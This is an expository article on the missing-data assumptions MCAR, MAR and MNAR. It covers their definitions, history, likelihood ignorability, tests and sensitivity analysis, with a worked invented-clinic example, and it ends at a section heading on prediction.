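# Missing completely at random, at random and not at random: what the three assumptions mean and why robustness shown under the first may not carry over

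## What do MCAR, MAR and MNAR mean?

Missing data are values that a data set has a place for but does not contain, as when a survey respondent skips the question about income or a blood sample never reaches the laboratory. Statisticians sort the reasons for these gaps into three classes. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the gaps are unrelated to the data. They are missing at random (MAR) when any link between the gaps and the data is explained by recorded values. They are missing not at random (MNAR) when the gaps depend on the missing values even after accounting for the recorded ones.

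The classification was developed for estimation, to help judge how far to trust a mean or regression coefficient that comes from incomplete data. It matters as much for a trained model that must predict from incomplete inputs. Developers often test such a model by deleting inputs by chance, which is MCAR by construction, and measuring how far its score falls. Whether the result also holds for patients who stay away because they are ill depends on how MCAR differs from MAR and MNAR.

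### The definitions

Let X = (X1, ..., Xd) be the inputs for one case, such as the entries in a patient's file, and let Y be the outcome that a model has to predict. The mask M = (M1, ..., Md) records which inputs are missing, with Mj = 1 if input j is missing and Mj = 0 if it is present. (Some works use 1 for observed instead.) For a particular mask m, x_obs denotes the values of the inputs that are present and x_mis the values of those that are missing. The missingness mechanism, which is usually unknown, is the rule that gives the probability of each mask for a case with given values, P(M = m | X = x, Y = y).

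Data are MCAR if the mask is independent of everything else:

P(M = m | X = x, Y = y) = P(M = m), for every m, x and y.

Data are MAR if, for every mask m, the missing values make no difference to the probability of m once the observed values are fixed:

P(M = m | X = x, Y = y) = P(M = m | X_obs = x_obs, Y = y), for every m, x and y.

Data are MNAR if that second equation fails for at least one mask. MNAR means only "not MAR", and *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) points out that even careful treatments of the subject tend not to define it separately. Some authors prefer the abbreviation NMAR for the same thing.

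MCAR is a special case of MAR, since a mask that depends on nothing does not depend on the missing values. In conversation, people often say "MAR" when they mean "MAR but not MCAR".

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates all three classes with a school survey of age, gender and obesity. Age and gender come from school records and are complete, while obesity has gaps because some students do not give their weight. The gaps look the same in the table whatever their cause. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, the gaps are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, the gaps depend on age, which is recorded, and are MAR. If obese students withhold their weight out of embarrassment, the gaps depend on obesity itself, which is the variable with missing values, and are MNAR.

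Y appears on both sides of the MAR equation because the outcome is usually recorded in the training data and so counts among the observed values. When the model is in use, the outcome is still unknown, so MAR also requires that the probability of the mask not vary with Y. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) writes these as two separate conditions and illustrates the difference with a model that predicts severe traumatic brain injury. One input is whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which staff learn by asking, but a patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer. If the injury alone determines who can answer, the gaps are MAR in the hospital's archive, where the diagnosis is recorded, and MNAR for a newly arrived patient, whose diagnosis is not yet known.

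*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models for network-structured data, divides MAR differently, into two assumptions. "Feature-MAR" requires that the observed inputs be the only inputs that affect the mask. "Label-MAR" requires that the outcome give no further information about the mask once all the inputs are known. MCAR implies both. The brain-injury case violates label-MAR because the injury, which is the outcome, directly affects whether the value is missing.

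### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Earlier work on missing values mostly compared ways of filling them in, such as using the mean or a regression prediction. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), Rubin called that period "extremely ad hoc" and recalled that authors almost always assumed, without saying so, that the values were missing completely at random. The phrase "missing at random" was already in use. In the abstract of a draft titled *Missing at Random*, Rubin (1973) complained that most articles assume it and then ignore the process that caused the gaps. He wrote the draft to give the phrase a precise meaning.

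Rubin published the theory in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which sought the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can leave the missing-data mechanism out of the analysis, a property now known as ignorability. The paper used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random", but not MCAR, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) observe in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*.

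"Observed at random" has since dropped out of most textbooks, but what the later literature calls MCAR is the combination of this condition and MAR. In *Missing data*, Doretti, Geneletti and Stanghellini (2017) define observed at random to mean that the probability of the mask stays the same when the observed values change and the missing ones stay fixed. MAR means that the probability stays the same when the missing values change and the observed ones stay fixed. If both conditions hold, the mask doesn't depend on any of the values, because any set of values can be turned into any other by changing the missing values first and then the observed ones, and neither change affects the probability. Doretti and colleagues cite the 1987 textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin for this combination.

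MAR has two definitions, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Rubin's, from 1976, concerned only the mask and observed values that actually occurred. Most later authors have required the condition to hold for every mask and every set of values that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues call the two versions "realised" and "everywhere" MAR, and they found several authors who gave the second definition while citing Rubin for it. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle disagreed over this difference in an exchange of letters. Heitjan described a variable that might have been missing for some people but happened to be present for all of them, and called the data MAR. Diggle replied that they were not, because the chance of observing the variable depended on its value. Diggle was right about everywhere MAR, but Heitjan was right about realised MAR, which always holds when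 no values are missing.

In *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, Mealli and Rubin (2015) make the same distinction between data that are missing at random and a mechanism that always produces such data, which they call "missing always at random". The equations above state the second, stricter condition. Assessing how a model will perform on future cases requires this condition, because those cases will have masks that do not appear in the present data set.

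### A clinic with four mechanisms

An invented clinic can illustrate the classes with numbers. A quarter of its patients belong to a high-risk group, and the clinic always records who does. The input that may be missing is a test result, which is abnormal for 50% of the high-risk group and 10% of everyone else, or 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20% of all patients. In both groups, 80% of patients with an abnormal result and 10% of those with a normal result develop the disease, which makes 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24% of all patients. Among 10,000 patients, 2,500 are in the high-risk group, 2,000 have an abnormal result and 2,400 develop the disease.

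Now let 30% of the results go missing, in four different ways.

(a) In the MCAR case, every result has a 30% chance of being missing because the laboratory's analyser sometimes breaks down and spoils whatever is in it. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a similar example, a weighing scale with a flat battery.

(b) In the MAR case, the result is missing for 75% of the high-risk group and 15% of the rest, so 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 30% of results are missing overall. This could happen if the clinic sends most of its high-risk patients to a specialist centre whose reports seldom reach the clinic's files.

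(c) In this MNAR example, 90% of abnormal results and 15% of normal ones are missing, so the overall missing share is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 30%. *MissHDD* (2025), a paper on filling in missing values, describes a plausible cause: patients with very high blood pressure or glucose tend not to come back for follow-up visits.

(d) In this MNAR case, the missing results are mostly normal. 6% of abnormal results and 36% of normal ones are missing, which makes 30% overall (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.36 = 0.012 + 0.288 = 0.30). Doctors skip the test when a patient looks well, and their impression is often right but nobody records it.

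None of the four rules depends on the disease itself. In (d), for instance, the doctor's impression is assumed to be only a rough guess at the test result. Each mechanism therefore belongs to the same class whether or not the outcome has already been recorded.

| Mechanism | Missing among abnormal results | Missing among normal results | Missing per 10,000 patients | Abnormal among the missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
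| (a) MCAR | 30% | 30% | 3,000 | 600 (20%) |
| (b) MAR | 52.5% | 24.4% | 3,000 | 1,050 (35%) |
| (c) MNAR, abnormal mostly missing | 90% | 15% | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) |
| (d) MNAR, normal mostly missing | 6% | 36% | 3,000 | 120 (4%) |

In row (b), the mechanism is MAR even though more than half of all abnormal results are missing, against about a quarter of the normal ones. This difference arises because abnormal results are common in the high-risk group, which loses most of its results. It disappears within each group, where 75% of both abnormal and normal results are missing in the high-risk group and 15% of both are missing in the rest. MAR allows a strong association between a value and its own absence, but only if that association disappears after accounting for all the recorded data.

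### Common misreadings

The University of Melbourne's *Missing data* page warns newcomers that the terms do not mean quite what one would expect, and Mohan and Pearl list several authors who consider "missing at random" a misnomer. In ordinary English, "at random" means haphazardly, but a MAR mechanism need not involve chance at all. If a clinic's policy is to test nobody under 40, and it records everyone's age, then age alone determines which results are missing, and the data are MAR. A mechanism can also involve chance and still be MNAR, as in (c), where an abnormal result has a one-in-ten chance of being recorded.

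MCAR, MAR and MNAR describe why values are missing, so it is also a mistake to read them as grades of severity, with MNAR meaning that a lot of data is missing. The share of values that are missing is called the missing rate, and it is 30% in every row of the table. A data set can lose 1% of its values to an MNAR mechanism or 90% to an MCAR one.

Whether data are MAR depends on which variables are considered, as well as on how the gaps arose. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its notation. Under mechanism (b), deleting the column that records who is in the high-risk group makes the data MNAR, although nothing about the patients or the specialist centre has changed. The probability of a missing result is 52.5% for patients with an abnormal result and 24.4% for the others, and no remaining variable accounts for the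 difference.

Recording more variables usually helps, but Mathur and colleagues show that adding even a completely recorded variable to an analysis can turn MAR data into MNAR data. In an invented example, night-shift work makes some patients miss their tests and also makes them sleep badly. A gland disorder, unrelated to working hours, makes test results abnormal and also disturbs sleep. The data include neither the shifts nor the disorder. Without a sleep score in the analysis, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. But among patients who sleep badly, those who do not work nights are more likely to have the disorder, so within that group the recorded results are abnormal more often than the missing ones would have been. Adding the sleep score has created a dependence between the results and whether they are missing. In a study of changes in sexual identity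 among members of the Stockholm Public Health Cohort, Mathur and colleagues concluded that income should be left out and that including it had pulled the estimated effects toward zero.

MCAR, MAR and MNAR are defined by probabilities, but the people who apply them think about causes, such as why a doctor ordered a test or why a participant moved away. The probability that a value is missing can depend on the value even when the value doesn't cause the gap. In another example from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a weighing scale wears out and fails more and more often, nobody notices, and the heavier objects happen to come later in the day. Weight has no effect on the scale's failures, but heavy objects are still more likely to have no recorded weight. The data are MNAR because nobody recorded the time of weighing, and could have been MAR if someone had.

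### Many mechanisms in each class

Each of the three names covers a large family, and two members of the same family can treat a model very differently.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the mask, which marks the missing entries, is independent of the data. The simplest version, which Ferrini and colleagues call uniform missingness, removes every entry independently with the same probability. They generalise it to a table of probabilities, one for each entry, so that some inputs can be missing more often than others. Under MCAR, whether one entry is missing can also depend, however strongly, on whether others are.

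Suppose a model has ten inputs and the missing rate is 30%. Under uniform missingness, a case keeps about seven inputs on average. Only 2.8% of cases (0.7 to the tenth power) keep all ten, and about six in a million lose all ten. Suppose instead that all ten inputs come from one device, which is offline 30% of the time for reasons unconnected with the data. Then 70% of cases are complete and 30% are blank. Or suppose that a site never installed three of the ten instruments, for reasons also unconnected with its patients. Then every case lacks the same three inputs and no others. All three arrangements are MCAR and have the same missing rate. But a model that fills gaps using related inputs could do well under the first and have no inputs to use in the blank cases of the second.

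MAR mechanisms are at least as varied. The mask may depend on a recorded group, as in mechanism (b), on a fixed policy such as an age limit, or on earlier measurements. For example, if a trial participant drops out after a bad reading, the gaps that follow depend on that reading. Because the reading was recorded, the data are MAR if nothing else drives the decision to leave.

When the earlier value in such a sequence can itself be missing, the data are MAR only if that value has no influence once it is missing. Suppose a doctor orders a second test after seeing an abnormal result on the first. If some samples for the first test are lost by accident before anyone reads them, the doctor has no result to react to, so the unseen value doesn't influence the order and the data remain MAR. But if the doctor reads the result and a clerk then loses the paper, the decision about the second test depends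 on a value that is absent from the file, and the data are MNAR. Mathur and colleagues arrive at this requirement, among others, when they translate MAR into statements about causes. Mohan and Pearl avoid the complication with a stricter definition, under which only variables that are never missing may influence the mask. The two definitions agree in the clinic example because only one input can be missing.

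MNAR is the most varied of the three classes because it covers every case that is neither MCAR nor MAR. In one kind, self-masking, a value's own size affects whether it is missing. Ferrini and colleagues mention patients who are less likely to report their weight once it passes a threshold. Censoring is the extreme form of self-masking. A gauge that goes up to 50 degrees and returns a blank above that loses every higher reading and no lower one. In opinion polls, people with weaker views may respond less often, so answers in the middle of the scale are missing more often than those at either end.

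Some MNAR mechanisms are not self-masking in any causal sense, such as the worn-out scale or an input whose gaps depend on another input that is also missing. Knowing that a result is MNAR is also not enough to determine whether its absence is a good or bad sign. A missing result is a bad sign in (c) and a reassuring one in (d), so a predictor that handles the blank correctly in one clinic would make errors in the other.

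### When there is no value to miss

The definitions assume that a value exists behind each blank. Mathur and colleagues state explicitly that the underlying value is well defined whether or not the analyst observes it. Real tables often contain blanks with no underlying value. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Impute*, give the example of a product catalogue with a column for battery life, where the entry for a book is empty because a book has no battery. Similarly, a survey respondent who has no job has no wage to record.

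When a question does not apply, as with the battery life of a book, it makes no sense to ask whether the gap depends on the missing value. Filling in an estimate of ten hours would distort the data and erase the useful fact that the question did not apply. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two masks, one for entries that never had a value and one for values that the recording process lost. The table shows the same "na" whichever mask applies, so telling the two cases apart takes knowledge or assumptions from outside the table. If someone knows that a question did not apply, they can record "not applicable" as a valid answer and then classify the remaining gaps as MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

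A medical test that nobody ordered is a borderline case of a missing value. Zhang and colleagues mention such tests as a case in which the absence itself may carry clinical meaning. In mechanism (d) it does, because the doctor didn't order the test after judging that the patient looked well. But the patient's blood had some composition that day, so the test would have given some result. In this sense, every patient in the clinic example has a result, whether or not anyone ran the test.

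## When can the reason for missingness be ignored, and can the data show it?

Analysts working with incomplete data seldom know the missingness mechanism. In a 1976 paper, Rubin worked out when the mechanism is ignorable, meaning that the analysis gives the same inference with or without it. His argument uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the data at hand, treated as a function of the quantities the analyst wants to estimate.

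### How the mechanism drops out

Let z stand for all the values of one case, inputs and outcome together, and split it into the observed part z_obs and the missing part z_mis. The full analysis needs two models. The first, f(z; θ), gives the probability of the values. Its parameter θ is what the analyst wants to know, such as the share of abnormal results. The second, g(m | z; φ), gives the probability of the mask m for a case with those values, and its parameter φ might be the failure rate of the laboratory's analyser. The product of the two is the probability of the values and the mask together. Since nobody has seen z_mis, the analyst has to add up this product over every value that z_mis could have had:

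L(θ, φ) = Σ f(z_obs, z_mis; θ) × g(m | z_obs, z_mis; φ), summed over z_mis.

(For continuous values, the sum becomes an integral.) In general, nothing simplifies, because g changes from one term to the next. But under MAR, the missing values make no difference to the probability of the mask once the observed values are fixed. So g is the same in every term and can come out of the sum:

L(θ, φ) = g(m | z_obs; φ) × Σ f(z_obs, z_mis; θ) = g(m | z_obs; φ) × f(z_obs; θ).

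The factor g no longer depends on θ, so it cancels from the ratio of the likelihoods at, for example, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1. The θ that maximises f(z_obs; θ) therefore also maximises the whole likelihood, and the analyst does not need to model the mechanism.

Rubin added a second condition, that the parameters be "distinct". Every value of θ must be possible with every value of φ or, in a Bayesian analysis, the two must have independent priors. Suppose a laboratory holds back randomly chosen samples for quality checks and sets their share at one and a half times the long-run share of abnormal results. The missing results are MCAR, but the parameters are not distinct because, on its own, a missing rate of 30% points to an abnormal share of 20%. An analyst who ignores the mechanism still gets a valid estimate, but doesn't use that information.

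Rubin wrote that ignoring the missingness mechanism under these conditions "always leads to correct inferences". Galati (2018), in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, points out that "correct" here means only that the analyst is using the right likelihood for the chosen model, which may still be wrong.

MAR also does not guarantee that the data can determine the quantity being estimated. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works like two independent switches and a lamp that lights when exactly one switch is on. When the lamp is lit, neither switch position is recorded. When it is dark, a coin toss decides which one is left out. The state of the lamp is always recorded and alone determines the probability of each pattern of missing values, so the data are MAR. But the records have the same distribution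 whether the first switch is on 20% of the time and the second 70%, or the other way round, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

### Why repeated samples ask for more

The derivation used only the mask and observed values that actually occurred, so it needs only the weaker "realised" MAR. This is enough for Bayesian analysis and for direct-likelihood analysis, which ranks values of θ by how probable each makes the data at hand.

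Bias, standard errors and confidence intervals describe how a method would perform over many possible data sets. Those data sets would have different masks, so we must be able to ignore the mechanism for them too. Seaman and colleagues show that everywhere MAR, which covers every possible mask and set of values, is enough to justify this for maximum-likelihood estimates and the intervals built on them, provided that the parameters are distinct.

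Suppose the clinic in the example sees ten patients a day under mechanism (c), which loses 90% of abnormal results and 15% of normal ones. On about 3 days in 100, all ten results arrive, so realised MAR holds and the day's likelihood for the share of abnormal results is the ordinary one. But the mechanism still violates everywhere MAR, and ignoring the reason for missingness gives badly biased estimates over many days. Across all days with at least one result, the share of abnormal results on file averages 2.9%, when the true share is 20%.

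Even everywhere MAR does not justify every calculation. The theorem that Seaman and colleagues give for an arbitrary statistic, such as the plain average of the observed values, requires MCAR. They also warn that, under MAR, analysts should compute standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood for the actual data. A common alternative averages the curvature over hypothetical data sets, but if this average leaves out the missingness mechanism, it is right only under MCAR.

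### The clinic's share of abnormal results

Ignoring the mechanism does not mean dropping the incomplete cases. The factor f(z_obs; θ) includes every patient and still uses the risk group of those without a test result. An analyst who averages only the recorded results discards that information.

Under (b), the MAR mechanism, 7,000 of 10,000 patients have results on file. Of these, 625 are in the high-risk group, where half the results are abnormal, and 6,375 are in the other group, where a tenth are abnormal. That makes 950 abnormal results, or 13.6%. The rate within each group is right, but the high-risk group supplies only 9% of the results although it makes up 25% of the patients. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients gives 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate under MAR.

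The same adjustment barely corrects the estimate in (c). The file holds 200 abnormal results among 7,000, or 2.9%. The share on file is 10.5% instead of 50% in the high-risk group, and 1.3% instead of 10% in the rest. Applying the correct weights gives 0.25 × 10.5% + 0.75 × 1.3% = 3.6%, which is still too low because the share within each group is too low.

| Mechanism | Abnormal among results on file | After adjusting for risk group | True share |
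|---|---|---|---|
| (a) MCAR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| (b) MAR | 13.6% | 20% | 20% |
| (c) MNAR, abnormal mostly missing | 2.9% | 3.6% | 20% |
| (d) MNAR, normal mostly missing | 26.9% | 25.4% | 20% |

Recording more about each patient would help somewhat. If the clinic also knows which patients later developed the disease, adjusting for both risk group and disease raises the estimate under (c) to 7.2%, which is still only about a third of the true value.

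Whether a mechanism causes bias also depends on the question. Under (c), 160 of the 200 patients with an abnormal result on file develop the disease (80%), as do 680 of the 6,800 with a normal one (10%). Both rates are correct, even though the complete records misstate how common abnormal results are. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data: A statistical framework for practice*, derive the general rule. A regression that uses only complete records is valid if, given the inputs, the chance of a complete record does not depend on the outcome. They apply it to a pooled analysis of sudden infant death and bed-sharing, in which three of the five studies had no data on alcohol and drug use. The designers of those studies had decided not to collect such data, so the gaps depended on the study and not on whether a baby had died. Dropping about 60% of the data reduced precision but should not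 have caused bias. The rule applies to regression estimates, and the next section discusses what to do when a new patient has no test result.

### Tests can reject MCAR

Under MCAR, patients without a result are a random sample of all patients, so they should resemble the others in everything the clinic recorded. In (a) they do, with 25% of both sets in the high-risk group. In (b), the high-risk group makes up 62.5% of the patients without a result and 8.9% of those with one. In (c), the figures are 43.8% and 17.0%. A sample of a few hundred patients would usually be enough to reject MCAR in either (b) or (c).

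The best-known test of this kind is Roderick Little's, from 1988, which extends the comparison to many variables and many masks. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

d² = Σ N_p (x̄_p − μ_p)ᵀ S_p⁻¹ (x̄_p − μ_p), summed over the masks p that occur.

For each mask p, N_p is the number of cases, x̄_p contains the means of the variables observed under that mask, μ_p contains the estimated overall means of the same variables, and S_p is their covariance matrix. Each term measures how far the means for one mask are from the overall means, allowing for ordinary variation. Under MCAR the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so a very large total is evidence against MCAR.

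Little's test is still the most widely used test for MCAR, but according to *Testing MCAR via covariances* (Aleksić, 2025), it is highly sensitive to the assumption that the data are multivariate normal. Aleksić's alternative checks whether missingness in one variable is correlated with the values of another. It detected departures from MCAR more often than Little's test in every simulated scenario.

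Some departures from MCAR are undetectable by any test. *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (Berrett and Samworth, 2022) identifies exactly which ones. For each mask, the data show the distribution of the variables observed under it. If a single distribution of all the variables could have produced all of these partial distributions, no test can reject MCAR more often than it would by false alarm. In the paper's simplest example, values are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and every negative value is missing. The remaining values look exactly like a sample from a one-sided distribution that lost half its values by coin toss. Similarly, if the clinic had no record of risk group or disease, nobody could reject MCAR under any of the four mechanisms, because a single column with gaps is always compatible with MCAR.

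The data observed under different masks can be incompatible even when each variable looks the same under every mask. Suppose that three variables are only ever observed in pairs, and that the first and third have a correlation of 0.71, as do the second and third. The first and second then can't have a negative correlation in the same population. If their observed correlation is −0.71, the data are not MCAR, and Berrett and Samworth's test can detect this without any complete cases.

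### No test can separate MAR from MNAR

Rejecting MCAR does not show whether the analyst can ignore the reason for missingness. Tests reject MCAR both when results are missing at random given risk group and when they are missing not at random, but adjusting for risk group gives the correct answer only in the first case. Analysts would need the missing results to tell the two cases apart, because they would have to check whether a result's value still affects whether it is missing within each risk group.

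Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. For any MNAR model fitted to a data set, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof starts by writing the model's joint probability in a different order:

p(z_obs, z_mis, m) = P(m) × p(z_obs | m) × p(z_mis | z_obs, m).

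P(m) is the probability of each mask, and p(z_obs | m) is the distribution of the observed values that come with it. Together they determine the model's fit to everything an analyst can see. The remaining factor is the distribution of the missing values given the observed values and the mask, and only the model's assumptions determine it. So one can replace it with the version that MAR requires, in which the mask gives no information about the missing values beyond what the observed values give. This makes the model MAR without changing its fit.

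In the clinic, where only the test result can be missing, the replacement takes one step, which is to assume that the missing results in each risk group are abnormal as often as the results on file for that group. The table applies this to mechanism (c), with risk group and test result as the only recorded variables. It uses 20,000 patients to avoid fractions.

| | High-risk group | Everyone else |
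|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result on file | 250 | 150 |
| Normal result on file | 2,125 | 11,475 |
| No result on file | 2,625 | 3,375 |
| Abnormal among the missing, under (c) | 2,250 | 1,350 |
| Abnormal among the missing, in the MAR counterpart | 276 | 44 |

The clinic has only the data in the top three rows, which are the same for the real clinic and its MAR counterpart. In the MAR counterpart, 52.5% of the high-risk group and 22.5% of everyone else lose their results, regardless of what the results are, and 720 of the 20,000 patients (3.6%) are abnormal, compared with 4,000 (20%) in the real clinic. Other scenarios fit the data equally well. The abnormal share would be 2% if every missing result were normal and 32% if every one were abnormal.

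Agreement between methods does not show that the data are MAR either. Mathur and colleagues note that, if every kind of case has some chance of being complete, at most one MAR distribution fits the observed data. Every method that assumes MAR and nothing more converges on that distribution as the sample grows, whether it fills in values, reweights cases or maximises a likelihood. An analyst of clinic (c) could get 3.6% from all three methods and mistake the agreement for evidence of MAR.

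Strong assumptions about the data can make it possible to choose between explanations of the missingness that fit the observed values equally well. Someone who assumed that Berrett and Samworth's numbers came from a bell curve would notice that half of the curve was missing, but that conclusion would depend on the assumption. Molenberghs and colleagues make the same point about published tests of MAR against MNAR, which are valid only if the MNAR model they use is correct.

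A survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia is a rare case in which estimates from incomplete data could later be checked against the true result. The survey was used to estimate the share of people who would both turn out and vote yes, but many respondents answered "don't know". Rubin and colleagues estimated 89.2% or 88.3% under MAR, depending on which questions they used, and 78.2% under an MNAR model. Counting all the missing answers as no gives 69.4%, and counting them all as yes gives 90.4%. The share in the plebiscite was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues later fitted nine models to the survey and obtained estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine reproduced the observed answers perfectly but gave widely different results for the missing ones, and all four had the same MAR counterpart, with an estimate of 89.2%. They conclude that MAR is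 a sensible main assumption. It worked well in Slovenia, but only the plebiscite could show this, and the same assumption gives 3.6% in clinic (c).

### Going back for the missing values

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing values. If the clinic in (c) recalled 200 randomly chosen patients without a result and tested them all, about 120 would be abnormal. Combining this 60% with the 2.9% on file gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2.9% = 20%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. This works only if the patients are chosen at random and most of them come. If those who stayed away the first time because they were ill stay away again, the second sample will be biased in the same way as the first.

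Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, did something similar with music. Recommendation systems learn from the songs users choose to rate, and developers usually test them on other self-chosen ratings. In 2006, Marlin and colleagues asked users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast radio service to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. The main analysis covered 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones. In about 1,700 cases, a user had rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so a change in users' standards did not explain the difference. When asked, 64.85% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

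Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on about 218,000 self-chosen ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The first model ignored the missingness mechanism and was off by 1.21 stars on average. The second included the probability that a user rates a song, given how much the user likes it. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the random ratings of 400 other users. The estimates ranged from 1.1% for a two-star song to 22.5% for a five-star song. The second model's average error was 0.71 stars, over 40% lower. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the self-chosen ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random ones.

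When the second model had to learn the mechanism along with everything else, it still beat the first model but lost much of its advantage, even with strong prior information. It tended towards a solution where nearly all the missing ratings were two stars. The equal-fit theorem would lead us to expect this, since even a large pool of self-chosen ratings contains little information to rule out such a solution. The random ratings from 400 people supplied that information.

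Marlin and colleagues note that a difference between the two sets of ratings is not conclusive evidence of MNAR, because a user's recorded ratings might account for which other songs that user rates. They consider the evidence against MAR compelling once the survey answers are added. Although the songs were chosen at random, the participants were not a random sample, since users joined by clicking a link.

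### Using knowledge of causes

When nobody can recover the missing values, the case for MAR has to rest on knowledge of how they came to be missing. Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can represent that knowledge. In (b), the risk group affects both the test result and whether the clinic receives it. This creates a path between the result and its absence, but adjusting for the risk group blocks it. In (c), illness both leads to an abnormal result and keeps the patient at home. No recorded variable lies on the path this creates, so adjustment cannot block it.

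Mathur and colleagues prove that, apart from coincidental cancellations, MAR is equivalent to two conditions on such a graph. First, no open path may connect a variable to its own missingness once the analyst has adjusted for the other variables. Second, if an open path connects a variable to the missingness of another variable, that path must stop operating whenever the first variable is missing. In the earlier example of a doctor who orders a second test after reading the first, the path from the first result to the missingness of the second stops operating if the first sample is lost unread.

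The result also gives a rule for choosing which extra variables to adjust for, since adjusting for some of them can make MAR fail. If any choice of variables achieves MAR, then in most cases it is enough to use the completely recorded ones that are direct or indirect causes of the variables of interest or of their missingness. Variables that are merely correlated with these are never needed to avoid bias and can introduce it. A clinician can dispute an arrow in the graph more easily than a statement about conditional probabilities, although none of this tests whether the graph is correct.

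### Varying the assumption

A sensitivity analysis asks how far the answer would move if MAR, or whichever assumption the main analysis used, were wrong. For an average, one unknown number determines the error. Chen and Heitjan (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Data via Unmeasured Confounding*, start from the identity

true mean − observed mean = missing rate × (mean of the missing values − mean of the observed values).

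In clinic (c), this is 0.3 × (60% − 2.9%), or 17.1 percentage points, the gap between 2.9% and 20%. The analyst doesn't know the 60% but can try a range of values and report the results.

Chen and Heitjan apply the idea to a 1993 survey of 6,136 students at the University of Edinburgh. When asked whether they had ever had sexual intercourse, 37.6% declined to answer. Of the others, 73.2% said yes, with a standard error of 0.72 percentage points. By the identity, the estimate would be off by one standard error if the percentage who had had intercourse differed by only 1.9 points between the students who declined and those who answered. In Chen and Heitjan's terms, a hidden trait would produce this error if it changed the probability of a "yes" by 14 points and was 14 points more or less common among those who answered than among those who declined. They conclude that the estimate is sensitive,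 although the largest bias in their main table is only about 3% of the estimate. The large sample makes the standard error small but does not reduce this kind of error.

Other methods require different inputs from the analyst. The method in *Uncertainty intervals for multilevel models with missing not at random data* (Genbäck, 2026) uses a plausible range for the departure from MAR to calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. If nobody can specify such a range, the method in *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure* (2025) finds the largest departure from MAR at which a result remains statistically significant. In clinical trials, the analyst may instead make an assumption about patients' outcomes after they drop out, for example that they fare like patients in the comparison group. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for bounded longitudinal outcomes*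 (2026) tested several such assumptions in simulations. In seven of eight scenarios, bias was smallest when the analysis used the same assumption that had generated the data.

Such analyses are uncommon. Carpenter and Smuk cite a 2004 review of 71 trial reports in leading medical journals, in which 89% had missing outcomes but only 21% reported a sensitivity analysis. A follow-up ten years later found little progress.

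### Bounding the distance from MCAR

MAR is an all-or-nothing condition, and Ma and colleagues object that it doesn't measure how far a mechanism is from MCAR. They instead treat the data as a mixture. For a share 1 − ε of cases, the mechanism is MCAR and records each value with probability q. For the remaining share ε, the chance of recording a value may depend on the value in any way. ε ranges from 0, where the data are MCAR, to 1, where the mechanism is unrestricted.

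For a single variable, ε and q follow from limits on the chance of recording a value. If that chance is between c₁ and c₂ for every value, the mixture has ε = c₂ − c₁ and q = c₁ / (1 + c₁ − c₂). Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an income survey in which people with low and high earnings responded less often. Social security records, which included the earnings of people who hadn't responded, showed that the response rate stayed between 60% and 85% across the income range, so ε = 0.25 and q = 0.8. In clinic (c), the chance of recording a result is 10% if it is abnormal and 85% if it is normal, so ε = 0.75 and q = 0.4.

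The error a given ε can cause depends on what the analyst knows about the distribution of the values. If the analyst knows it is a normal distribution, the mean can be estimated more and more accurately as the sample grows, even when ε is close to 1, although the improvement is extremely slow. This is possible because the missingness mechanism can remove values but cannot add them. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, some of the worst-case error remains however large the sample.

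The limits have to come from outside the data. Suppose the analyst of clinic (c) knows that the chance of recording a result is between 10% and 85%. Patients with an abnormal result on file make up 2% of all patients, so the true share of patients with abnormal results lies between 2.4% (2% / 0.85) and 20% (2% / 0.10). The true share is at the top of that range. If the analyst instead borrows the limits of 60% and 85% from the income survey, the range narrows to between 2.4% and 3.3% and excludes the true share.

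## What is the best prediction when some inputs are missing?

An analyst in clinic (c) cannot tell from the files how common abnormal results are, but may still predict the disease well. When a new patient has no test result, the clinic can use the share of earlier patients without a result who developed the disease, without knowing what their results would have been. Whether that share is the right prediction depends on what the clinic wants to know.

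### Two targets

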